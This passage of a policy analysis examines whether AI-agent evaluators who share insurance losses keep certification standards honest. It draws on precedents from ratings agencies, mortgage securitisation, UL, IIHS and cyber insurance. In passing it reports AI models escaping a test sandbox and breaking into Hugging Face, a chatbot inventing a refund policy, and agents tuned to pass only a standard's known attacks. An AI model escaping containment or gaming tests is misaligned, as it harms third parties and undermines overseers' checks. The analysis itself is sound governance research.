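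The NAIC's own analysts had earlier reviewed 109 securities that had moved to private ratings. Nearly all had better grades than the NAIC's staff would have given, by an average of 2.74 notches, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. The gap was about three notches at small agencies and two at large ones. But the NAIC withdrew the report in May 2025 after rating agencies objected, so its figures deserve less weight than those in the later studies.

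Stricter checks may be helping. Since 2022 insurers have had to give the NAIC the reasoning behind each private rating, and since January 2026 its staff can challenge a rating they think is unreasonable. In Drexler and Polacek's data, the link between the reform and private ratings was strongest in 2021 and had disappeared by 2025. Disclosure may have made ratings harder to inflate. It could also be that other insurers had caught up, since the total kept rising.

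The rules are still in dispute. In September 2026 the NAIC defended its supervision to Senator Elizabeth Warren, citing its power to challenge private ratings (Claims Journal, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, 2026). A month later life insurers were resisting a change to the capital rules for asset-backed securities (St. Clair, *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments*, 2026).

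A carrier that insures AI agents has no such reason to want easy certificates today, but it would have one if regulators let it hold less capital against certified agents. It might then charge a risky agent the right premium and still prefer an evaluator that certified the agent.

### Investors who kept the worst slice

The best evidence in favour of shared losses comes from commercial mortgages, loans on buildings such as offices and shops. When a bank packages these loans into securities, a specialist investor usually buys the riskiest 5% or so of the deal, known as the B-piece. This investor takes the first losses, so it inspects the loans before the sale and can ask the bank to remove any it dislikes. Investors in the safer parts of the deal benefit from these inspections without paying for them.

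During the boom, B-piece buyers could sell much of their risk to other investors by packing B-pieces into CDOs. In *Does Skin-in-the-Game Affect Security Performance?*, Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani (2019) compared deals by how much of the B-piece the buyer had sold. The more the buyer sold, the more likely the safer tranches were to default later, even after the researchers accounted for what investors could have known at the time.

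The result held up when the researchers accounted for the possibility that buyers simply sold more of the deals they thought were bad. To do this, they used the fact that large buyers found it easier to sell, because a CDO needs a big pool of B-pieces. Investors in the safer tranches had not demanded extra interest when the B-piece buyer sold out, so those investors either didn't know about the sale or didn't see why it mattered.

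Home loans also provide some evidence that bearing losses keeps standards up. In *How Important Is Having Skin in the Game?*, Demiroglu and James (2012) studied securities backed by Alt-A mortgages, many of which went to borrowers who had not fully documented their income. The securities lost less when the lender that made the loans was affiliated with the firm that packaged them or collected the payments. This difference was mostly in pools with many poorly documented loans, where a lender's own checks mattered most. But affiliated firms may also have shared information more easily or cared more about a common reputation, so the study does not isolate the effect of bearing losses.

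Since December 2016, Dodd-Frank has required anyone who packages commercial mortgages into securities to keep at least 5% of the credit risk or find a B-piece buyer who will hold it for at least five years. In *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, Furfine (2020) found that the loans became safer. Borrowers took out smaller loans relative to the value of their buildings, and their income covered the payments more comfortably. They also paid noticeably higher interest rates.

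Furfine measured the terms of the loans, not their eventual losses, so his study shows that lenders became more cautious but not how many defaults this prevented. Some of the extra caution, including the higher interest rates, may have kept out good borrowers.

Keeping the loans did not always make lenders careful. Washington Mutual, once the largest savings bank in the United States, held tens of billions of dollars of mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed. It failed in September 2008. Citigroup also lost heavily on CDOs, which it had largely kept for itself. Both companies held far more than 5% of the risk.

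### Why 5% worked better than 100%

| Who had money at stake | How much they could lose | When the losses came | What happened to standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage insurers | The first 20% to 30% of each loan, but with a dollar of capital for every ten of risk | Mostly from 2008, soon after the worst loans | They refused fewer loans and kept prices the same |
| Bond insurers | All missed payments, but with two or three cents for each dollar guaranteed | From late 2007 | They guaranteed mortgage CDOs as almost free of risk |
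| Carriers that used MGAs in the 1980s | All claims, while the MGAs earned commission | Up to decades later | The MGAs accepted bad risks at low prices |
| Life insurers with private ratings | The bond, with savings on capital in the meantime | Over the life of the bond | Prices reflected the risk, but the ratings did not |
| B-piece buyers | The bottom 5% of a deal, less whatever they sold | Over several years | Deals did better when buyers kept more |
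| Packagers of commercial mortgages since 2016 | At least 5% of the credit risk, unless a B-piece buyer took it | Over several years | Loans became safer and more expensive |

The mortgage insurers agreed to cover a much larger share of losses than the B-piece buyers did, but they had mostly promised money they didn't have. A B-piece buyer pays for its slice at the start, so it can't escape the loss by going bankrupt if the loans go bad. An AI evaluator whose profit commission can't fall below zero has even less at stake than a thinly funded insurer, because it can lose only future income.

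The B-piece buyer also had more power to refuse loans than a mortgage insurer did. A bank needed a buyer for the riskiest slice of the deal, and that buyer could reject individual loans. A mortgage lender that met resistance from one insurer could send the loan to another the same day.

This suggests measuring an AI evaluator's stake in its decisions by how much of its own money it could lose. If it must leave $500,000 in cash with the carrier for five years, and the carrier can use that cash to pay claims, the evaluator has a stake like the B-piece buyer's. If it only promises to cover $500,000 of claims from an account containing $50,000, its stake is a tenth as large. And if the developer can replace the evaluator at any time, the evaluator must weigh the possible loss of even a cash deposit against the fees it would lose by being strict.

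More money at stake would have addressed the mortgage insurers' thin capital and the B-piece buyers' habit of selling their holdings. It would have had much less effect on the bond insurers, who thought their money was safe. A larger stake can still give an uncertain firm a reason to spend more on assessing risk, but a firm already sure that its money is safe has no reason to do so. A bond insurer in 2006 would have seen decades of guarantees with hardly any losses as a good reason to be sure.

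## Safety testing bodies funded by insurers

Fire insurers helped start Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Car insurers pay for the crash tests of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) cites both as evidence that testing is honest when insurers' money depends on it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works at AIUC, draws a similar lesson.

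Insurers paid for both UL and IIHS and benefited from accurate tests. But neither worked under an arrangement like AIUC's, in which the tester's income falls when a product it has passed causes an insured loss.

### A laboratory for electrical fires

In 1893 Chicago held a World's Fair with miles of electric wiring in buildings made of plaster and jute. Fire insurers considered refusing to cover it, then hired William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, to check the wiring. He opened a testing laboratory the following year. According to Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the organisation's authorised history, his backers were fire insurers and some makers of electrical equipment, though Weil mentions only the insurers.

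The insurers had good reason to want accurate tests. They already covered many of the buildings where people were installing electric lights, and they gained nothing if the laboratory approved a dangerous socket.

The insurers who funded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) were mainly interested in fire. Merrill's first official test, in 1894, was of an asbestos paper whose maker said it would neither burn nor absorb water. He found that it did not burn but did absorb water. UL and other fire experts later helped to make asbestos popular in homes and schools. Asbestos saved many lives by slowing fires, but it also killed people who breathed in the dust. UL had been set up to reduce fire losses, so it had little reason to look for lung disease.

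Merrill thought products needed more than one good test. From 1906 UL let manufacturers put its label on products, and it sent inspectors to factories to check that the goods matched the sample it had tested. *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints a 1914 speech in which Merrill said that UL's inspectors worked at about 1,000 factories and that manufacturers had used 40 million labels in the past year. In some industries UL also collected and retested products that had been in use for months or years. An AI evaluator could likewise test the agents that airlines are running, as well as the version the developer submits.

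A council of 22 outside experts had to approve every product report from UL's engineers. Many council members came from insurance companies, and according to UL's history, none had a personal or business conflict of interest.

### What happened when manufacturers took over the bill

UL's own history dates its financial split from the insurers to 1917. Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, a company history, says UL began supporting itself on manufacturers' fees 22 years after its founding, which would be 1916.

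Both sides had wanted some distance. The insurers' national board feared being drawn into lawsuits over test results, and Merrill did not want outsiders to think that UL served the insurers' agenda. He also complained that the board's press notices exaggerated its contribution to UL's running costs, so manufacturers may have been paying for much of the work before the split.

UL has now depended on the companies it judges for more than a century, about five times as long as insurers supported it. If insurers' money had been the only thing keeping the certification bar up, the bar should have dropped soon after 1917. The case of electric irons suggests that it didn't. Irons went on sale in 1912 and became very popular, but early models often started fires. According to Wernick, UL did not list one until 1926, when a model with automatic temperature control passed its tests. (Its refusal did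 not keep the other irons off the market.)

UL's method of charging probably helped keep its standards honest, because manufacturers paid for a test whether or not the product passed. Around 1916, only about half of products passed. UL also took pride in not acting as a consultant to companies whose products failed, whereas AIUC may spend months helping a developer prepare. UL could still earn more from a pass than from a failure, because only products that passed needed labels and regular factory inspections.

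Insurers also kept much of their influence over UL after they stopped funding it. A manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938, and insurance experts continued to sit on its councils.

Demand for the mark was probably the most important protection. Trout and colleagues report that insurers, retailers and wholesale buyers came to treat UL's mark as a basic test of an electrical product. Electrical codes also require some products to carry the mark of UL or another approved laboratory. A manufacturer would gain little by moving to a less strict laboratory if shops and building inspectors did not accept that laboratory's mark.

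A standard can also weaken when officials require certification, as happened when regulators relied on credit ratings. But a fire insurer that accepts a badly tested heater has to pay for the fire, and a building inspector gains nothing from a lenient certification mark. So it matters whether the people who require a certificate would suffer if it were wrong.

Weil gives another reason why manufacturers' fees did not corrupt UL's standards. The people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they want a safe one. He thinks this demand for safety will be weaker for advanced AI, because much of the harm may fall on people who neither bought nor used the system.

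UL's effect on safety is difficult to measure. In 1996 it published a standard for devices that cut the power when damaged wiring produces sparks, and the US electrical code began to require them in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failures fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Other improvements in wiring and appliances must have contributed. The fall also came some eighty years after insurers stopped funding UL, so it is little evidence of how their money affected safety.

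UL's commercial testing business, UL Solutions, joined the New York Stock Exchange in 2024. It now has outside shareholders who expect profits as well as clients who want their products to pass, but it has not been listed long enough to show whether this affects its standards.

### Crash tests that car makers cannot refuse

Car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959. IIHS buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes the ratings, so a manufacturer cannot hide a poor rating or avoid it by choosing an easier tester. Many insurers fund IIHS jointly, and it earns nothing extra when a car does well.

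IIHS's budget also does not automatically fall when a car it rated highly injures someone. The insurers pay those claims, including claims from people outside the car. As Weil notes, IIHS therefore rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, information a manufacturer's customers might not have paid for.

The ratings predict what happens in real crashes. In 2011, IIHS's own researchers compared cars hit on the driver's side. After they accounted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, drivers of cars with the best side-crash rating were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars with the worst.

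This shows that the test measures something important, but it doesn't show how much safer the ratings made cars. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in cars from 1995–1999, and they attribute much of the improvement to design changes that IIHS's ratings prompted. Government safety rules also became stricter over that period, so the ratings can't account for all of the improvement.

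Manufacturers can game a test even when the tester is honest. In 2012 IIHS introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Four years later it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all of which had earned the top rating on the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn that rating on the passenger side. Some manufacturers had strengthened the side they knew IIHS would test.

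IIHS responded by rating the passenger side too. Car makers weren't paying for the tests, so it didn't have to worry about losing their money. AI developers could likewise train an agent to resist the attacks in a published standard while leaving it vulnerable to others. An evaluator that adds unexpected attacks may expose this weakness, but it also risks annoying the clients who pay for the test.

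### Insurers that inspect what they insure

Boiler insurers come closer to the arrangement AIUC's founders describe. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866 and now Munich Re's subsidiary HSB, employed engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. The boiler's owner paid the premium, but the insurer chose the inspector and paid the claim if the boiler exploded.

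Boiler explosions became much rarer during the twentieth century. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurers' inspections, because states and engineering societies also introduced construction codes in those years.

Boilers suit this kind of insurance unusually well because an explosion destroys insured property immediately, and the insurer soon learns that its inspector missed something. By contrast, an AI agent that wrongly refuses refunds may never produce a claim.

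Insurers also sent inspectors into factories. In the early twentieth century, US states made employers responsible for injuries at work and required them to carry insurance. Injured workers did not have to prove that their employer had been careless, so more of the harm became insured losses. Trout and colleagues report that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, and they partly credit insurers' inspectors and safety engineers.

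Nuclear power is a stronger example because plant operators have little choice of insurer. American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on some of the insurance that plants must carry. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), the company employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on what it finds. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators also set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. A mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, gives discounts to plants that do well.

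Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that serious safety incidents at US nuclear plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten. (Trout now works at AIUC but did the research before joining.) Government inspectors also supervised these plants, so it is impossible to isolate the insurers' contribution.

### Why cyber insurers did so little testing

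Cyber insurers pay when hackers break into a client's computers, so they too have reason to find out how well each client is protected. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them.

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that cyber insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used two-step logins even if it had forgotten to turn them on for some old accounts. Most insurers set their prices by a company's revenue and industry, and better security often did not reduce the premium.

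An insurer can profit without knowing which of its clients are careful. Suppose each client pays a premium of $14,000 a year and clients cause an average of $10,000 each in claims. The insurer earns $4,000 per client before other expenses. If a proper technical test costs $5,000, testing every client would turn that profit into a loss unless it also reduced claims or attracted better clients. Much the same problem arises in Bauer's model of professional firms, where an insurer acting alone buys no audit.

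Crude pricing worked until ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020. Insurers had not expected the increase and raised their premiums sharply. Trout points out that insurers have since improved. Some now scan clients' systems continuously, and insurers broadly agree on requiring certain defences, including two-step logins.

CSIS says the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a proper way to verify clients' security, but it also says that underwriters' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice. These claims are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if insurers mostly required defences that were easy to ask about.

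Competition may have delayed even those simple requirements. An insurer that insists on two-step logins risks losing clients to one that doesn't. Trout and colleagues argue that ransomware losses might have risen less if reinsurers and market supervisors had pushed for minimum standards earlier.

Some cyber insurers also found a way to reduce claims without reducing harm. After a breach, the lawyers they provided sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing findings with the client, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This made it harder for the client to learn from the attack. An AI evaluator whose revenue depends on insured losses could have a similar incentive. A written record that the developer knew about a fault might help a victim win a claim, so the evaluator could earn more by leaving the fault out of its report.

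### Insurers as private regulators

Legal scholars disagree about whether insurance reduces harm. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made an influential case in 2012 that it can, and the Cato Institute published a shorter version. They argue that government regulators are usually no better informed than insurers and are not paid according to their results. Insurers can use what they know to set prices, inspect clients and refuse to cover dangerous ones.

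Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think the case that insurers make their clients more careful is greatly exaggerated. Insurance makes people less careful because somebody else will pay for the damage, which is known as moral hazard. Much of what insurers do to encourage care only limits this problem, which insurance created. A deductible, for example, gives clients a reason to be careful by leaving part of their losses uninsured, but they would have even more reason if they had no insurance at all.

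Trout reviews mixed evidence on whether insurance makes policyholders more careful. Jin and Vasserman found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. Cohen and Dehejia found strong evidence that car insurance made drivers less careful. Pollution insurance appears to have reduced disasters such as oil spills, but cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless.

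Trout concludes that insurance is most likely to help when companies would otherwise take too little care, for example because they could not pay for a disaster they caused. Even then, the insurer must reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. An AI developer that could go bankrupt after a major failure meets the first condition, but cyber insurance shows that insurers don't automatically meet the second.

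Abraham and Schwarcz also explain why an insurer may not bother to make its clients safer. Suppose an insurer spends $30,000 on testing an AI agent and repairing its faults. The repairs reduce expected insured losses from $100,000 a year to $60,000. If they are finished halfway through the policy year, the insurer saves $20,000 before the policy ends. A rival that spent nothing on testing can then offer the developer a premium based on the safer agent. The first insurer has to match that price or lose the client. Either way, it loses $10,000 on the testing and repairs, even though they would prevent $100,000 of losses over two and a half years.

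Research that makes every client safer has the same problem on a larger scale. If it costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of insured losses across the industry, an insurer with a tenth of the market saves only $5 million and won't fund it alone. If ten such insurers split the cost, each pays $1 million and saves $5 million.

Trout accepts this objection and looks for cases where insurers overcame it. Nearly all the best-known successes involved mutuals, whose owners benefit directly from fewer losses. Studies also find that insurers with a monopoly spend more on preventing losses, because no rival can take the benefit. Abraham and Schwarcz themselves accept that specialised insurers can be quite effective.

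Medical insurers have shared the work with doctors. When malpractice premiums for US anaesthetists rose in the 1970s, insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society began pooling confidential claims to study what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting safer practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment and drugs probably explain part of the fall, but the project gave doctors information that no single insurer's files could have provided.

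### Shared funding and no reward for a pass

The precedents differ in who could replace the tester and in who bore the losses:

| Tester | Who paid | Who chose the tester | Did the tester's own income fall with losses? | Safety record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL until about 1916 | Fire insurers and manufacturers | Insurers backed the laboratory, and manufacturers applied to it | No | Little direct evidence |
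| UL since then | Manufacturers, whether they passed or failed | Manufacturers, though many buyers insisted on UL's mark | No | It refused to list unsafe irons, and electrical fires have fallen since 1996 |
| IIHS | Many car insurers together | The insurers, and IIHS picks the cars | No | Drivers of highly rated cars are less likely to die in a crash |
| Boiler insurers | Boiler owners, through premiums | The insurer | Yes | Explosions became rarer as construction codes also improved |
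| American Nuclear Insurers | Plant operators, through premiums | The insurer, and operators had little choice of insurer | Yes | Serious incidents fell, with government inspectors also involved |
| Cyber insurers | Clients, through premiums | The insurer, though clients could switch insurers | Yes | Little technical testing for about 20 years |
| AIUC | Developers, plus insurers' payments | The developer | Partly | No published claims |

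The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tests well although it bears no insured losses directly, while cyber insurers bore losses and tested little. Whether the tester itself bears losses therefore cannot explain the difference between good and bad testing.

Many insurers jointly supported IIHS and the early UL, the strongest precedents. Those insurers wanted to know which products were dangerous, and none had to worry about paying alone for research its rivals would use. IIHS earns nothing for a good rating, and UL charged the same test fee whether a product passed or failed. Since they gained little or nothing by passing a product, neither needed a share of losses large enough to offset that incentive.

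Unlike UL and IIHS, AIUC has a financial stake in losses, but it also has a greater need for that stake because it can earn more by passing an agent than by failing it. If AIUC charged the same fee whether an agent passed or failed, and earned no commission on insurance, its incentives would be closer to UL's around 1916.

Weil accepts that bearing risk does not guarantee good testing, which is partly why he wants liability insurance to be compulsory and backed by enough capital. He also calls bearing risk necessary, but this is true only in a broad sense, because UL and IIHS did not insure the products they tested. They worked for, or depended on, insurers who would pay if the tests were wrong.

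AIUC's researchers seem to recognise the value of shared funding. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers and reinsurers create a body similar to IIHS to study how failures spread among AI agents and how to make agents safer. They do not propose that this body take over certification, but it could help keep certifiers honest by buying access to certified agents, testing them and publishing the results.

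It isn't clear that insurers will pay for an AI safety testing body. In the 1890s, fire insurers already covered the buildings where people were installing electric wiring, so they could expect to save money by funding tests. Insurers are in a similar position with AI for now. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in ordinary business policies that neither mention AI nor charge extra for it.

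But many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from those policies. An insurer that no longer pays for AI losses has no financial reason to fund AI testing. If exclusions cut insurers' savings from the $10 million research project to $5 million, down from $50 million, the project would lose money even if every insurer shared the cost. The research could still greatly benefit the public, because the harm would continue after insurers stopped paying for it.

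## Which harms from AI reach the evaluator's income

An evaluator that earns a share of insurance profit loses money only when a policy pays. For that to happen, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the AI system, have a legal right to compensation and claim it. The policy then has to cover that kind of harm, within its limit and during its term. Each of these conditions keeps some harm from affecting the evaluator's income.

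### From $1 million of harm to $24,000

Suppose an evaluator lowers its certification bar, and the agents it now passes cause an extra $1 million of expected harm. The percentages here are invented:

- 40% of the harm, or $400,000, falls on people with a legal claim against a developer.
- Those people pursue and prove half of that, or $200,000.
- The developers' policies cover 60% of what they prove, so the insured loss is $120,000.
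- The evaluator gets 20% of the profit on the policies, so it loses a fifth of that, or $24,000.

The evaluator loses 2.4 cents for each dollar of harm. Even if it bore the whole insured loss, it would lose only 12 cents.

In an earlier example, another month of red teaming cost the evaluator $50,000 and had to prevent $250,000 of insured losses to pay for itself. If only 12% of harm becomes insured loss, that month has to prevent nearly $2.1 million of harm. And if only half of certified developers buy insurance, it has to prevent almost $4.2 million.

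These averages hide large differences between kinds of harm. Here are three ways the airline's agent could do $1 million of damage, again with invented percentages:

| What the agent does | Harm with a legal claim | Share of that proved | Share of that covered | Insured loss | Evaluator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks passport numbers | 90% | 70% | 80% | $504,000 | $100,800 |
| Lets a hacker into another company's systems | 30% | 30% | 50% | $45,000 | $9,000 |
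| Wrongly refuses 5,000 refunds of $200 | 90% | 2% | 50% | $9,000 | $1,800 |

The leak costs the evaluator 56 times as much as the refused refunds, although the total harm is the same.

### Harm that nobody reports or can prove

CSIS cites an estimate that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against US businesses in 2025, up 140% in a year. But insurance claims for AI liability are still sparse, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*.

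Many of the best-known lawsuits involve severe harm and a defendant that can afford to pay. In November 2026, for example, parents sued Google after their 13-year-old daughter spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with its AI (Love, 2026, *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*). By contrast, the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented cost the airline only 812 Canadian dollars, so an insurance policy with a $50,000 deductible would have paid nothing.

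Insurance may itself bring more claims. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a policy memo, cites research showing that injured people and their lawyers are more likely to sue defendants who can pay. A passenger's lawyer might ignore a startup with no money but sue it if it had a $1 million policy. More claims would tie the evaluator's income more closely to harm.

Counts of known incidents are a poor guide to how much harm goes unreported. In an analysis included in Trout and colleagues' blueprint for AI insurance, AIUC estimates that known incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while AI use grew about 350% a year. Known incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over that period. The data are noisy, according to the blueprint. AI may have become safer, but people may also have stopped reporting ordinary failures as they got used to AI.

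Even when someone notices a harm, proving its cause can be expensive. An investigator may need records of what the agent read, which tools it used and what instructions its developer gave it. If a malicious instruction on a web page misled the agent, the page may have changed since. A passenger who lost $2,000 won't pay $30,000 to find out why, and Trout and colleagues expect that few claims will be large enough to justify the most detailed investigations.

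A certification standard can help by requiring developers to keep good records, as Trout and colleagues recommend. But an evaluator that shares in the losses has reasons both for and against requiring records that could help victims win.

### When the victim is an outsider

Liability insurance can pay people who never bought or used the product, so the insurer has to care about harm to them. This is a large part of Weil's case for insurance.

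James Gates, who says he came to suspect that his wife was poisoning him, is suing OpenAI over the claim that ChatGPT drafted the plan, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over Claim That ChatGPT Drafted Lethal NC Poisoning Plan* (2026). If courts hold developers responsible for harm like this, the developers' insurers may have to pay for it. But a court may well blame the user instead, and Trout and colleagues expect insurers to struggle to price or control criminal misuse.

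An AI developer can also harm a company it has never dealt with. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they escaped a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to CSIS, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and so had little leverage. It asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to help defend against such attacks, but OpenAI had not agreed.

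A victim in that position might claim on its own cyber insurance. The loss would then be insured, but under the victim's policy, which doesn't affect the evaluator's commission. The evaluator would lose money only if the victim's insurer recovered the payment from the developer and the developer's insurer had to cover it.

Customers do have contracts, but these often limit what they can recover. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other model providers offer similar terms, CSIS reports. (They make an exception for some copyright and other intellectual property claims.)

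If the airline agent's developer used the same cap and charged the airline $60,000 a year, the airline could claim only $60,000 of a $2 million loss caused by the agent. After a $50,000 deductible, the insured loss would be $10,000 and the evaluator would lose $2,000, or a tenth of a cent per dollar of harm. Passengers did not sign the contract, so it would not limit their claims in the same way, but each would usually have less money at stake and less reason to sue.

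### What the policies leave out

Ordinary business policies have often covered AI losses only because they never mention AI, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove this cover. The broadest excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a trained system that can create content such as text, images or code.

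Some insurers have written broader exclusions. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, which Jones Day (2026) quotes, applies to any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which could include software much older than chatbots. It also extends to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a victim's lawyer could trigger it just by alleging that AI was involved. Haynes Boone, a law firm, found similar wording in an actual policy, though it advises clients that they may be able to negotiate such clauses.

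The exclusions affect small businesses as well as large ones. Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* describes a study of 4,078 filing records for AI exclusions, of which 3,955 involved types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly carry.

It is less clear how many exclusions are in force. CSIS puts regulators' approval rate above 80%, but Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* puts it at just over 41%, with less than 1% of requests rejected. The two figures may count different filings, or many requests may still have been pending. Approval also only permits an insurer to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own.

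These exclusions reduce the share of AI harm that insurance pays for, but they don't directly reduce the evaluator's stake. The evaluator earns commission only on the specialist policies it helps to sell, so it never lost money when an ordinary policy paid for an AI failure. If developers respond by buying specialist cover, more harm will reach the evaluator's income. So far most companies haven't bought any, according to Erin Kenneally, whom Hinton (2026) interviewed for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*. (Kenneally's company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so it would benefit from a larger market.)

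Specialist policies also leave some losses uncovered. CSIS puts their highest limits at $25 million to $50 million, with AIUC at the top of that range. An AI clause that AXA XL adds to its cyber insurance covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

In their blueprint, Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including invented facts, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply more than 80% of the AI models that businesses build on.

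This exclusion would protect insurers from many simultaneous claims caused by one shared fault, but it would weaken the evaluator's incentive. Suppose the airline's agent invents a refund rule because of a fault in the model it runs on. AIUC tests for invented facts, but under the exclusion the evaluator would lose nothing by missing the fault. An insurer would struggle to separate the model's mistakes from the developer's, and Trout and colleagues admit that the exclusion is unenforceable without detailed records.

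How a policy counts claims can matter as much as what it covers. Suppose a faulty update makes the agent overcharge 1,000 passengers by $300 each, and the developer has to repay them. If the policy treats this as one claim with a $50,000 deductible, the insured loss is $250,000 and the evaluator loses $50,000. If it treats each passenger as a separate claim, every claim falls below the deductible and the evaluator loses nothing.

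The effect can reverse for very large losses, because a single claim may use the limit only once. After the September 11 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI insurance policies specify which failures count as a single loss.

### Catastrophes beyond any insurer's capital

Once a loss reaches the policy limit, further harm costs the evaluator nothing. With a $50 million limit and a 20% share of insured losses, an evaluator would lose $10 million on a policy whether the agent did $51 million of damage or $5 billion. An evaluator whose profit commission cannot fall below zero would lose far less.

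Developers of the most capable models cannot buy nearly enough insurance to cover their largest possible losses. CSIS reports that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright dispute. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. Weil estimates that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more.

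Weil concedes that extreme, very unlikely disasters will barely affect premiums, because an insurer would go bankrupt before it could pay for them. But he argues that insurance can still help prevent them, because the precautions are largely the same as those against ordinary losses. Better security against theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring reduce the risk of both. The Hugging Face break-in supports his argument, since it involved the kind of containment failure that could also lead to a much worse outcome.

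This overlap doesn't guarantee that insurers will demand enough precautions. Suppose better containment would prevent $200,000 a year of expected insured losses and also remove a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a $50 billion catastrophe, which is worth another $5 million a year to society. If the containment costs $150,000 a year, an insurer has good reason to require it, and everyone else gets the larger benefit for free. If it costs $300,000, the insurer has no financial reason to require it, even though the benefit to society far exceeds the cost.

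Some precautions also have little effect on ordinary losses. An insurer would learn almost nothing about a customer-service agent's likely claims from testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. AIUC certifies agents, which their developers mostly build on other companies' models. An excellent test of the airline's agent could therefore leave the underlying model's most dangerous capabilities unexamined. For such risks, Weil, like Trout and colleagues, turns to other measures, including government backstops.

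### Claims about an agent that no longer exists

Suppose the airline's agent gets its certificate in January and leaks passport numbers in November. The passengers sue the following spring, and the case settles a year later. By then, the developer may have replaced the model, the safeguards and most of the code. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, so the standard will also have changed several times.

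Some liability policies are "claims-made", meaning they cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. If the developer's policy ended in December and the developer didn't renew or extend it, the lawsuit in spring would produce no insured loss, even though the leak happened during the policy year.

Delay alone doesn't weaken the incentive much, as long as the people who set the standard expect to still be at the evaluator when the loss arrives. If the evaluator expects to lose $24,000 in three years and discounts future money at 8% a year, the loss is worth about $19,000 today.

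Delay does much more damage to what the evaluator can learn. Trout and colleagues say useful claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set standards and prices. They also report that the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, after eighteen months agents could complete tasks about 23 times as long. Claims involving the old agents would be of little use for predicting how the new ones fail.

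### Can testing replace loss data?

AIUC argues that insurers can price an agent's risk without waiting for claims. In the blueprint's pricing method, an insurer estimates how often an agent fails, how much each failure costs and how heavily customers use the agent. It then adjusts for the agent's design, the industry and the chance of many agents failing together. The insurer uses ordinary tests to estimate how often the agent fails, and red teaming to get an idea of how bad a failure could be. These results are available immediately and describe the current agent.

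Suppose tests find that an AI agent makes a costly error in one of every 10,000 conversations. If the agent handles 500,000 conversations a year and each error costs the insurer $2,000, the insurer can expect 50 errors and $100,000 of losses a year. If a careless evaluator found only half of the errors, the insurer would expect 25 claims and get about 50, so it would probably notice within a year.

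But if the same $100,000 of expected loss came from a 1 in 50 chance of a $5 million claim, the evaluator could underestimate the risk by half for decades without the insurer noticing. Insurers can therefore use claims to check how well the evaluator tests for common failures, but not for rare and serious ones, where careless testing would do the most damage.

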